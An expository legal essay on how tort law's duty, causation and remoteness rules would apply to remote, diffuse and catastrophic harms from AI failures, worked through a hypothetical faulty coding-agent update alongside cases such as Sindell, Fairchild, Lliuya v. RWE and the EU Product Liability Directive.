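# Remote and Diffuse Harms in Liability and Penalties for AI Failures

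## What remote and diffuse harms are, and how the law charges for harm

Courts use liability law to decide who pays when one person's conduct harms another. Much of it developed around accidents in which one person directly injured another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes a leading case in which a farmer tried to keep his hayrick from catching fire, made matters worse, and had to pay when the fire spread to his neighbour's cottages. An artificial intelligence (AI) system can also cause harm directly, as when a driverless car hits a cyclist. But thousands of businesses may use the same AI model at once, and its errors may hurt people who have never heard of the company that built it.

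Remote harm follows an act only after several other events or other people's decisions. For example, an AI model writes a faulty maintenance schedule, an engineer approves it, and a year later a pump fails and floods a cellar. Diffuse harm falls on many people, or on a shared good, so that each share is small or hard to trace, as when a billing program overcharges two million customers by fifty cents each. Catastrophic harm is on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, more than the responsible company could pay. For example, an AI controller at a chemical plant opens the wrong valve and releases gas that kills most of a town's residents.

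These are separate problems, and a rule that solves one may do nothing for the others. The flooded cellar is a remote harm, but only one owner needs repairs. The overcharge is diffuse but direct, since nothing stands between the program and the customers' money. The gas leak is also direct, and its victims are easy to identify, but no company could pay for them all. A court hearing the cellar case has to decide whether the developer is liable for harm so many steps away, while the overcharge may never reach court because each customer lost only fifty cents.

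Some diffuse harm has no individual victim. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of election interference, which is hard to describe as injury to a person or damage to property. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sorts AI harms by how complex they are and how long a response takes. Insurers are already piloting policies for the simplest group, such as losses from a chatbot's invented statements, while slow, collective harms of the environmental kind exceed what insurance markets can absorb. This sorting is more useful to insurers than to judges, because courts may award nothing for a loss even when the victim is clear and the amount is easy to calculate.

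### Damages and penalties

A company that causes harm may have to pay damages to the victims, a penalty to the state, or both. Victims recover damages mostly through tort law, which covers wrongs between people even if they have no contract with each other. The victim brings the case and must show that each element of the claim is more likely than not to be true, whereas a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss. Punitive damages, which also go to the victim, are added to punish and deter, and are very rare outside the United States.

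A penalty is a fine, civil or criminal, that the state collects. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a safety rule even if nobody was harmed, whereas a tort claim for compensation requires an injured person. So a company may still have to pay for a failure that hurts no one in particular, provided a legislature had already written a rule against it.

Tort law has two main standards. Under negligence, a defendant pays only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for harm it caused, however careful it was. Courts apply strict liability mainly to unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives, and to some defective products. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the US today, because no state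 court has clearly settled whether software is a product.

Writers on AI disagree about whether that is good enough. The essay *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* treats the need to prove negligence as a serious gap and proposes strict liability instead. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with reforms, partly because a developer that must pay for all the harm a powerful model causes, but isn't paid by everyone who benefits from it, may hold back useful functions. In October 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of US law, approved a project to develop principles for AI cases from existing tort doctrine.

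### What a claim must pass

An example from van der Merwe and colleagues shows the steps. Researchers testing a new model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. Suppose the worm destroys a dentist's patient records, and the dentist sues the company.

She must first show that the company owed her a duty of care. Everyone owes strangers reasonable care not to physically injure them or damage their property, but Ramakrishnan notes that the duty covers purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. She must then show breach, meaning that the company took less care than a reasonable developer would have. The test is objective, so the farmer with the hayrick lost even though the court accepted that he had done his best. Under strict liability she would not have to prove breach.

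Then she must prove factual cause, meaning that her records would have survived without the company's conduct. Even if she does, the court may find that her loss falls outside the scope of liability, the legal limit on which of the harms it caused a defendant must answer for. Lawyers also call this limit proximate cause or remoteness, and it commonly excludes injuries the defendant could not have foreseen. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer from the American research institute, lists duty, breach, factual causation and proximate cause as the four elements of negligence.

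The dentist will be fully compensated only if three more conditions hold. First, her loss must be a type that courts recognise. Destroyed property qualifies, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tort law gives no general protection to a person's interest in the continued availability of things she relies on but does not own. Second, the court must put a figure on the loss. Third, the company must be able to pay. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay the full award judgment-proof.

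A harm must pass all seven steps to result in payment, so modest doubts at each step can make payment unlikely. For example, if claims for some kind of harm had an independent 80% chance of passing each step, only about 21% of them would be paid.

### Why it matters how much of the harm a company pays

Economists have a precise account of what goes wrong when most of the harm drops out. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, starts from three quantities. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the size of the harm. The cost to society is

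x + p(x)h

and the right amount of care is whatever makes this sum smallest. At that point the last dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected harm. A company that pays h whenever an accident happens faces the same sum as society does, so its cheapest course is also the best one. Hence the economic aim of liability: a company's expected payments should equal the expected harm, which is probability times size.

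Suppose a developer can spend $1.5m on extra tests that cut the chance of a $1bn failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The tests reduce expected harm from $10m to $5m, so they are clearly worth the money. But if only a fifth of the harm leads to payments, as in the case of the seven steps, the tests reduce the developer's expected bill under strict liability from $2m to $1m. The developer would be spending $1.5m to save $1m, so it skips the tests.

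Such gaps can matter less under negligence. If a court would treat the missing tests as a breach, a developer expects to pay $2m if it skips them and nothing if it runs them, so it runs them. This works only where judges know what the right tests are and charge a careless developer for the whole failure. If they charge it only for the failures that testing would have prevented, the saving from testing falls back to $1m. But a careful developer still pays nothing towards the remaining $5m of expected harm, and Shavell shows that companies in this position do too much of the risky activity, however carefully they do it.

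The formula also suggests that if injurers pay in only one case out of five, a court can charge five times the harm in that case, so that the expected payment equals the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) therefore argue in *Punitive Damages* that punitive damages should ordinarily be awarded only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Existing law fits poorly with their view, because courts look mainly at how reprehensible the conduct was.

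### Tort as the correction of a wrong

Many philosophers of law think that this picture mistakes what a tort case is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ernest Weinrib objects that economists give one reason why the defendant should pay (so that companies take care) and another why the claimant should receive the money (so that victims sue), but no reason why this defendant owes it to this claimant. Richard Posner, a founder of the economic school, more or less accepts this description. He sees the claimant as a kind of private attorney general, whose damages are the reward for bringing the case.

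Weinrib replies that judges instead ask whether the defendant was careless towards this claimant in particular, and whether the danger that made the conduct careless is the one that hurt her. Under the theory of corrective justice, which goes back to Aristotle, damages repair a wrong that one person did to another. *Explanation, Human Nature, and Tort Theory* quotes Jules Coleman's version of the principle, that people responsible for the wrongful losses of others have a duty to repair them.

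Economists answer that two-party lawsuits can serve public ends, as in US antitrust law, where private claimants sue over harm to a whole market. That is true, but it answers only part of the objection. Weinrib's side can accept that lawsuits deter and still point out that courts reason about one past transaction and never consider how much deterrence the next company needs.

The two accounts disagree about remote and diffuse harm that never leads to a successful claim. For Shavell, such harm weakens the incentive to take care. For Weinrib, a person can suffer a loss although nobody violated her rights, in which case she has suffered a misfortune but has no claim, and charging the developer would be an error. Ramakrishnan believes that justice between the parties is at the core of tort doctrine, but he mostly sets it aside for AI. He finds it plausible that when the risk is gigantic, such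 as a biological catastrophe, preventing the harm outweighs fairness between two litigants. That argument is persuasive for catastrophes, but it helps much less with a shopkeeper who loses a day's takings, where the stakes are ordinary and the two accounts still disagree.

### Consequences without bounds

In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a lender's negligence claim against accountants who had carelessly certified a rubber importer's balance sheet. The lender had relied on the balance sheet and lost its money. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". AI failures raise the same worry in three forms.

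Factual causation alone gives a court no place to stop tracing harm. Suppose a computer worm destroys a dentist's records. A patient's treatment is delayed by a month, he misses a job interview because of the toothache, and he cannot pay his landlord. None of this would have happened without the worm, so the worm is a factual cause of each harm.

The number of claimants has no limit either. The people who depend on a machine have suppliers, customers and families of their own, so nobody can say in advance how many people might sue if it fails.

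Finally, compensation has no upper limit, because it depends on the size of the loss, and a loss can exceed what any company could pay. This form can occur without the other two. In the gas leak, the causal chain is short and the claimants are known, but the total is still ruinous.

Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for large-scale harm because "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability seems to them unfair or socially undesirable. Indeterminacy is a reason for caution, because a company can hardly plan for or insure against a liability that nobody can estimate. Size alone is a weaker reason, since Shavell shows that a ceiling on damages pushes expected payments below expected harm, which leads companies to take too little care and engage in too much risky activity. His theory supports damages below the harm only when the injurer is risk-averse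 and uninsured, so that reason applies only to risks that insurers refuse to cover.

### The update failure

Each of the following sections applies its rule to the same invented case, the update failure. A software supplier uses a developer's coding agent, an AI system that writes and ships software with little supervision. The agent sends a faulty update to the supplier's 10,000 client firms.

| Loss | Who bears it | Total | Each |
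|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged data and equipment | The 10,000 firms | $0.2bn | $20,000 on average |
| Lost profits | The same firms | $1.5bn | $150,000 on average |
| Other financial losses | 3 million other people | $6bn | $2,000 |
| Deaths | Hospital patients | 200 that day, against the usual 160 | 8 provable one by one |

The financial losses come to $7.7bn, and more than three-quarters of that falls on people who were never the supplier's clients. There were 40 more deaths than usual that day. For 32 of them, the only evidence is the day's total, and nobody can say which patients would otherwise have lived.

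The developer has an annual turnover of $10bn, and $5bn in combined assets and insurance. If every claim for financial loss succeeded, it could not pay them all, even before a court awarded anything for the deaths. A failure of this kind also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1tn of harm, which is 200 times what the developer could pay. That risk adds $1bn of expected harm to every such failure, including those where the worst does not happen.

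## Proving the cause when harm is statistical or has many sources

Most of the families in the update failure would lose their cases because they could not prove factual cause. Courts usually apply the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and they read the "more likely than not" standard of proof as a probability above 50%. The dentist whose records the worm destroyed passes easily, because the records would normally have survived without it.

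The test works badly when a failure only raises the rate of something that happens anyway. Hospital records prove that the faulty update killed 8 of the 200 patients who died that day. About 160 of the other 192 would have died anyway, so each of their families can show only about a 17% probability (32 in 192) that the update caused the death. All 192 families lose, although the update killed about 32 of their relatives.

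A more exact estimate of the day's extra deaths would not help them. A daily count of 160 typically varies by about 13 in either direction by chance, so the failure may have killed as few as 15 patients or as many as 65. Even if it killed 65, it would account for only 57 of the 192 unexplained deaths, or 30%.

The same test can also make a company pay too much. Suppose 400 patients had died and no records explained any of the deaths. The failure would have caused about 240 of them, so every family could show a 60% probability that it caused their relative's death, and the developer would pay for all 400. The threshold is a doubling of the usual death rate. If a medical model raised deaths by a tenth in every hospital in a country, and nobody could trace any particular death to it, its developer would owe the families nothing.

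Proving the cause is hard for a different reason when harm has many sources. If a hundred factories pollute a river, and the waste from any ninety would have killed the fish, each factory can truthfully say that the fish would have died even without its waste.

### Four ways round the test

Judges have relaxed the but-for test mainly in cases about drugs, asbestos and medical mistakes. To compare their solutions, suppose that a court values each death at $6m. The 40 deaths then total $240m of harm, and under the but-for test the developer pays $48m for the 8 deaths it is proven to have caused.

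Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and decades later nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. Over many cases, a company with a fifth of the market pays for about a fifth of the harm, which is roughly what it caused.

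The rule in *Sindell* does not help the 192 families, because it dealt with doubt about who had made the drug. The families know who built the coding agent but cannot prove that it killed their relatives. The rule would suit a case in which several cloud companies run copies of the same open model and nobody knows whose copy wrote the faulty code. It makes less sense for rival models, which, unlike DES pills, do not share the same faults.

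English judges faced a similar gap in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). The workers had mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had carelessly exposed each of them to the dust. Scientists could not identify which employer's dust had started the cancer. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held liable every employer that had materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006) the Lords decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created, but Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma the same year.

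The UK Supreme Court later applied the *Fairchild* rule to a single careless employer. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a factory had raised a woman's risk of mesothelioma by 18% above the risk from asbestos in the general air, and her employer had to pay in full. The update failure raised unexplained deaths by a similar proportion, from 160 to 192. But judges have limited the rule to causes that work in the same way, as two sources of asbestos do. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), a premature baby lost his sight, and a hospital's excess oxygen was one of five possible causes. The Lords refused to infer that the oxygen had caused his blindness. Hospital patients die of strokes, infections and other causes, so the 192 families are in the same position as Wilsher. If a court extended *Fairchild* to them, the developer would owe $1.2bn for $240m of harm. Under *Barker*, it would owe each family $1m.

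Courts in many US states compensate a patient for a lost chance of survival. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), doctors diagnosed a man's cancer late, which cut his chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. His family failed the but-for test because he would probably have died anyway, but the Washington Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Courts that accept such claims commonly multiply the full damages by the reduction in the chance, here 14 percentage points. English judges rejected a similar claim in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). US courts mostly restrict these claims to patients suing those who treated them, so a software developer would have a strong defence.

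The usual formula would also give the families very little. Suppose the hospitals held 16,000 patients that day. The 32 unexplained extra deaths then cut each patient's chance of surviving the day by 0.2 percentage points, a loss worth $12,000. If only the 192 bereaved families collect, they receive $2.3m in total. The total would match the harm only if all 16,000 patients collected, and courts do not normally compensate patients who were put at risk but recovered.

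Proportional liability avoids this by starting from the deaths. Each claimant receives her damages multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused her loss. Each of the 192 families would therefore receive a sixth of $6m, or $1m.

| Rule | Each of the 192 families | Developer's total bill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary but-for test | Nothing | $48m |
| Market share | Nothing | $48m |
| Increase in risk, full payment, if extended to hospitals | $6m | $1.2bn |
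| Increase in risk, payment by share, if extended to hospitals | $1m | $240m |
| Loss of chance, usual formula | $12,000 | $50m |
| Proportional liability | $1m | $240m |

Proportional liability makes the developer pay an amount equal to the harm it caused, as Shavell's theory requires. But about 160 families receive $1m each for deaths the developer did not cause, while the 32 families it wronged receive only a sixth of what it owes them. On Weinrib's view this is a serious fault, because damages should repair a wrong done to the person who receives them. The ordinary test does no better by that standard, because it gives those 32 families nothing. His objection is therefore much stronger against how the rule divides the money than against making the developer pay it.

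The rule has no natural lower limit on the probability of causation. If a chemical raised the rate of a common cancer by 1%, every patient with that cancer would have a claim, usually worth less than the cost of bringing it. A court would need either to set a minimum probability, which would recreate the problem of the 50% threshold on a smaller scale, or to find a cheap way to handle claims in bulk.

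### What the climate cases add

Climate claimants have pushed attribution further than anyone else, because almost everybody contributes to the harm. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz in Peru, owns a house below a glacial lake. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company, arguing that its emissions had helped to melt the glaciers and so raised the risk of a flood. According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, he attributed 0.47% of emissions since the Industrial Revolution to RWE, a figure that had fallen to 0.38% by the time of the judgment. He asked the company to pay the same share of the cost of protecting his house, and that share came to about €17,000.

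The Regional Court of Essen dismissed the claim in 2016 on but-for grounds. According to the law firm Ashurst, the judges reasoned that the flood risk would remain without RWE's emissions, and that emissions mix too thoroughly for anyone to trace a particular harm to a particular company. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this reasoning on 28 May 2025. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a German legal blog, it held that every emission adds to the warming, so the risk would be slightly lower without RWE's share. The court considered that difference enough to establish causation.

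RWE also argued that 0.38% was a drop in the ocean. The court replied that RWE's share should be compared with those of other emitters, and by one ranking RWE was the 42nd-largest emitter among the major companies. It added that a company of RWE's size could have known since the mid-1960s that burning coal contributes to the melting of glaciers. The court did not accept that this reasoning would expose every motorist to a lawsuit. One person's contribution is too small to create liability, according to the court's press release, as translated in EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025).

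Lliuya lost because he could not show a real danger to his house. The court's experts put the chance of floodwater reaching it within 30 years at about 1%, and expected a wave only a few centimetres high. His side wanted to multiply the risk by two to four to allow for further warming, but the court said the probability would still be below 5%. It preferred a study of the site to general statistics.

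The judgment is therefore weaker authority than its admirers suggest. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, points out that the court never had to decide whether RWE's emissions had contributed to the melting. The result did not depend on the passages on liability, which makes them obiter dicta, and Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) notes that they do not bind other courts.

Lliuya's 0.38% is also a different kind of number from the families' 17%. If the science is right, RWE's gases contributed a little to all of the warming, so a judge who makes it pay 0.38% of the cost is charging it for something it did. The families' case is different because the update failure either killed a particular patient or had nothing to do with his death. The reasoning from Hamm therefore doesn't help them, but it would fit AI harms that build up from many contributions, for instance if thousands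 of automated accounts run on a dozen companies' models flooded a public complaints service until it stopped working.

Scientists have tried to calculate each company's share of the damage. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) applies the but-for test by running thousands of computer simulations for each region, with and without a given company's emissions, and comparing the heat (Insurance Journal, *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability*, 2025). It then uses economic research to estimate the income lost to the extra heat. By this method, Chevron's emissions very likely caused between $791bn and $3.6tn of losses over 1991–2020. Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* gives a total of $28tn for 111 companies, with five of them responsible for $9tn.

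Callahan and Mankin's conclusion that the scientific case for climate liability is closed goes too far for a courtroom. The top of the Chevron range is more than four times the bottom, and an estimate for a region's economy does not show which farm lost its harvest. The method also covers only heat. Catanoso observes in *Study in Nature lays out new pathway to assess climate liability* that someone suing over a hurricane would have to trace several further steps, from a warmer sea to a wetter storm to a flood. Everett and Tomb (2025) object in an opinion article, *The Faux Science of Outlawing Fossil Fuels*, that Callahan and Mankin's study takes catastrophic warming for granted. That complaint is about climate science in general and does not address the harder question of how to get from a region's losses to one claimant's loss.

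Some US states have tried to remove the problem of proof by legislation. Vermont passed a law in 2024 that makes companies strictly liable for climate costs if they extracted or refined fuels responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gases. New York followed the same year with a larger scheme, described in Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds New York’s Climate Superfund Law Preempted By CAA* (2026). Companies above the same threshold for 2000–2024 would have paid a total of $75bn over 25 years, divided by a statutory formula based on their emissions, so no claimant would have had to link a company to a particular flood.

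Two federal judges have struck down New York's law. On 31 August 2026 Chief Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that the federal Clean Air Act pre-empts it, leaving the state no room to act. She relied on a 2021 appeal decision that stopped New York City from suing oil companies under state tort law. Mother Jones' *Judges keep striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back* (2026) reports that Judge Kevin Castel reached the same result in September. The challenges to Vermont's law were undecided in early September, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act*. On 5 October the US Supreme Court heard a related dispute over whether Boulder, Colorado, may sue Exxon and Suncor under state law. One justice is not taking part, and a 4–4 split would let Boulder's case proceed, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid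 to block major climate-change lawsuit*.

These rulings concern the division of power between states and the federal government, especially over air pollution, and neither judge held that charging companies by share is unfair. *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers*, from The Pulse of NH, quotes Boulder's lawyer at the hearing comparing his case to that of a Californian who releases a computer virus that does damage in Colorado. Nobody, he argued, thinks that only federal law can provide a remedy there. So a state law charging AI developers for shared damage might avoid the argument that defeated New York. But its drafters would need a way to measure each developer's share. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, but the volume of a model's output is a poor measure of harm, because a million words from one model may be harmless and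 a million from another may contain a working virus.

### What AI changes about proof

Large AI models are hard to interpret even for their developers, and some scholars expect this to defeat negligence claims. Ramakrishnan thinks the worry is exaggerated, because courts judge careless drivers and employees without knowing how the human brain works, and they can judge a developer by its policies, its testing and its accident rates.

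Ramakrishnan takes a narrower problem more seriously. A claimant must prove that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused her injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, she must show that the test would have prevented the harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI, argues that AI's opacity will often make this impossible. Ramakrishnan replies that US judges already ease the burden of proof in such cases. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded the warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi went further, reasoning that if conduct was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happened, a jury may find that the negligence caused it.

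This could bring the hospital families before a jury, since an update is careless partly because hospitals depend on the software. If the jury found for all 192, the bill would be $1.2bn, the same as under *Fairchild* without its limits. Relaxed proof works best when the doubt is about one event, and it can heavily overcharge defendants when applied to a whole group.

Investigators can rerun an AI failure as an experiment, which they cannot do with a human accident. They can restore the coding agent as it was, give it the same job a thousand times, and count the faults. Suppose the agent ships a faulty update in 30 of 1,000 runs without the missing test and in 10 of 1,000 with it. Skipping the test then accounts for two-thirds of the faults, which is enough for the claimant to prove causation. If the test would only have cut the number to 20, the share is one-third and her claim fails, although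 the developer was careless in both cases. The experiment requires the exact version of the model, its instructions and a record of the information it had at the time.

Those records are often the weak point. In *Acting with AI* (2026), Yao treats the log of an agent's steps as the main evidence of where an action went wrong, and proposes that reasonable developers should have to keep logs fit for an investigation. Ramakrishnan points out that causation rules currently create the opposite incentive. A company that serves a model through its own computers can log each use, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anybody can run it unobserved. Victims of a cyberattack may then be unable to show which model the attacker used, so the more dangerous release can leave the company with less legal risk. Under negligence, the company still risks a jury finding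 the release careless. In his view, strict liability removes that deterrent.

Logs could decide the hospital cases as well. Suppose they show that the faulty update reached only some hospitals, which normally see 30 deaths a day between them, and that all 40 extra deaths happened there. These hospitals then had 70 deaths, of which 8 have a proven cause. The failure caused about 32 of the other 62, or 52%, so all 62 families now pass the but-for test, and the other 130 have no claim. The facts about each patient are the same as before, but the court now places him in a different group. A developer with such logs therefore has a strong incentive to withhold them.

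A task may also pass through several models. If one company's model plans an update, another's writes it and a third's approves it, the harm may occur only if all three fail. Each failure is then a but-for cause, and causation is no harder to prove than usual. It is harder to prove when one model made the mistake and nobody can tell which. Market-share liability does not fit, because the models were doing different jobs, and *Fairchild* would apply only if every model's developer had been careless.

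When one model fails in the same way at 10,000 firms, causation becomes easier to prove in some ways. A single investigation can serve all of them, and so many identical failures make coincidence an implausible defence. But if every hospital runs the same software, there is no unaffected hospital for comparison, so investigators have to estimate the extra deaths using data from earlier days.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

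The European Union has changed its rules of proof with some of these problems in mind. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defects. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the whole sum from any of them, which deals with part of the problem of several models in one chain.

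A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but she gets two kinds of help. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume certain facts unless the company disproves them:

- It presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
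- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- It presumes either or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

Some of this builds on earlier decisions of the EU's Court of Justice, which Mondaq's *Defective by design* summarises. In 2015 the court allowed judges to treat a pacemaker as defective because its model failed unusually often, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. The same reasoning applies well to copies of the same AI model.

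Under the new rules, the hospital families should find it easy to prove a defect, since the update visibly broke the software, but causation remains hard to prove. A judge might presume that the failure caused a patient's death if she regards deaths as typical of such a breakdown. But the developer may rebut the presumption, and its best evidence is the same 17%, which means that five patients in six would have died anyway. The presumption for complex cases requires a likely link, and 17% is too low for that. The directive is much more useful when the evidence exists and the company holds it. A developer that never kept logs cannot disclose them, and the presumption against companies that withhold evidence covers only evidence at their disposal.

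The directive also excludes most of the financial losses from the update failure. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for work. Financial losses count if they follow from one of these. So the 10,000 firms cannot use the directive to recover their $1.7bn, and the 3 million other people cannot use it to recover their $6bn unless the failure also injured them or damaged their own property or data.

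The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of those claims. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims over harm from AI systems (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). The Commission withdrew it in 2025, seeing no prospect of agreement, so fault-based claims remain under each country's own rules of proof. A firm that lost a week's profits to the faulty update would need those rules both to obtain the agent's logs and to show that the developer's carelessness caused the loss. Even then, it would face a separate objection in many countries because its loss is purely financial.

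## How far along a chain of events liability reaches

A claimant who proves factual cause can still lose because her harm came too many steps after the careless act. For example, a court may deny recovery to a landlord who goes unpaid because a computer worm destroyed a dentist's records. Judges have proposed several rules for deciding where liability ends, mostly in cases about ships, railways and fires.

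### Rules from accident cases

The rule most generous to claimants comes from the English Court of Appeal's *In re Polemis & Furness, Withy & Co* (1921). Stevedores moving cases of benzine, a fuel like petrol, carelessly dropped a plank into a ship's hold. A spark ignited the vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The arbitrators found that nobody could reasonably have expected a spark, although a falling plank could obviously do some damage. The judges still made the charterers, who answered for the stevedores, pay for the ship. Under this rule a defendant pays for all direct consequences of a careless act, and in Lord Justice Scrutton's words "the fact that its exact operation was not foreseen is immaterial". The arbitrators' finding was doubtful. According to *Re Polemis*, a later comment on the case, Professor Goodhart thought that anyone could have foreseen an explosion of petrol vapour.

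The Privy Council, a London court that heard appeals from Australia, rejected the *Polemis* rule in *The Wagon Mound* (1961) and limited liability to foreseeable kinds of harm. A ship's engineers had carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. More than two days after the spill, it caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The judges accepted a finding that no reasonable engineer would have expected this oil to burn on water. The oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways, which was easy to foresee, but the judges did not think this made the defendant liable for the fire.

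The owners of two vessels that burned in the same fire also sued, and won. In *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, the evidence showed that a competent engineer would have recognised a small but real risk of fire. The judges held that this was enough for liability because stopping the spill would have cost nothing. The wharf owner had had good reason not to offer such evidence, since its own men had gone on welding above the oil, and under the local law of the time any carelessness on its part would have defeated its claim. So what a court finds foreseeable depends partly on what each side has an interest in proving.

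In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), New York's highest court focused more on who could sue than on which harms counted. Two guards helping a man onto a moving train knocked a parcel of fireworks out of his arms. The fireworks exploded, and heavy scales at the other end of the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. Cardozo, writing for four of the seven judges, rejected her claim. He reasoned that the guards might have been careless towards the man with the parcel, but could not have foreseen any danger to a woman standing so far away, so the railway had breached no duty to her. Judge William Andrews, dissenting with two others, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the whole world, and that a court should ask only whether the harm was too remote. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe modern US law in terms closer to Cardozo's, with a company owing a duty to everyone its activities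 foreseeably put at risk.

The American Law Institute tried to state the underlying idea more exactly in section 29 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. A defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. In the Institute's example, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing over the gun was careless because she might have shot someone, not because the gun was heavy, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe. Similarly, suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that teaches people to pick locks. The developer may be liable to people whose houses a user burgles, but not for the day's pay a user loses when he becomes so absorbed in the instructions that he misses his stop.

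### The German tests and the contract rule

German courts start from the theory of adequacy, which the physiologist Johannes von Kries developed in the 1880s. Under this theory, defendants are not liable for harm that their conduct could have caused only through a very peculiar and improbable course of events. The judge assesses this from the viewpoint of an exceptionally well-informed observer at the time of the act, who also knows whatever the defendant knew. Such an observer can foresee almost anything, so the theory excludes very little.

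For this reason German courts also ask whether the rule that the defendant broke was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In a 1968 case, a man was hurt in a road accident. While treating him, doctors discovered an unrelated brain disease, and he had to retire early. Without the accident nobody would have found the disease so soon, and such discoveries are not especially unlikely. But the Federal Court of Justice refused to compensate him for his lost earnings, because traffic rules are not meant to prevent the discovery of existing illnesses. The reasoning is close to section 29, but German judges look at the purpose of a legal rule, while American judges look at the dangers that made the conduct careless. The difference matters for financial loss, because the main German tort provision protects only listed interests, such as life, health and property.

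Contract law has a narrower rule. In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), the crankshaft of a flour mill in Gloucester broke, and the owners sent it away as a pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it late, and the mill stood idle for several extra days. The court refused to award the lost profits because a carrier would not normally expect a mill to have no spare shaft. Under its rule, a party that breaks a contract pays for losses that arise naturally from the breach, or that both parties had in mind when they made the contract. English judges later held that a foreseeable kind of loss can count in tort even if it was very unlikely, whereas in contract it must have been a reasonably likely result.

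The usual justification is that contracting parties can discuss risks beforehand. The mill's owners could have explained that they had no spare, and the carrier could have charged more or taken extra care. In the update failure, the supplier can tell the developer that it serves hospitals, and the two can agree on a price that reflects the danger. The 3 million other people could not negotiate in this way, which is a good reason for tort law to protect strangers more generously than contract law protects customers.

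### The kind of harm and its extent

Under the foreseeability test, the defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but not necessarily its extent. The thin-skull rule is the familiar example (Americans often speak of an "eggshell" victim). In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), a splash of molten metal burned a worker's lip. The burn triggered cancer in tissue already prone to it, and he died. His employer had to pay for his death, although a reasonable employer would have foreseen only a burn.

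A US appeal court applied the same principle in *Petitions of Kinsman Transit* (1964). In Buffalo, ice broke a badly moored ship loose. The ship struck another and set it adrift, and both crashed into a bridge that city workers had failed to raise in time. The wreck and the ice dammed the river, flooding property for miles upstream. Nobody would have predicted this sequence, but a drifting ship can obviously damage things along a river, including by blocking it. The court held the careless parties liable for the flooding, and Judge Henry Friendly did not think they should be excused just because the damage was much greater than anyone would have expected.

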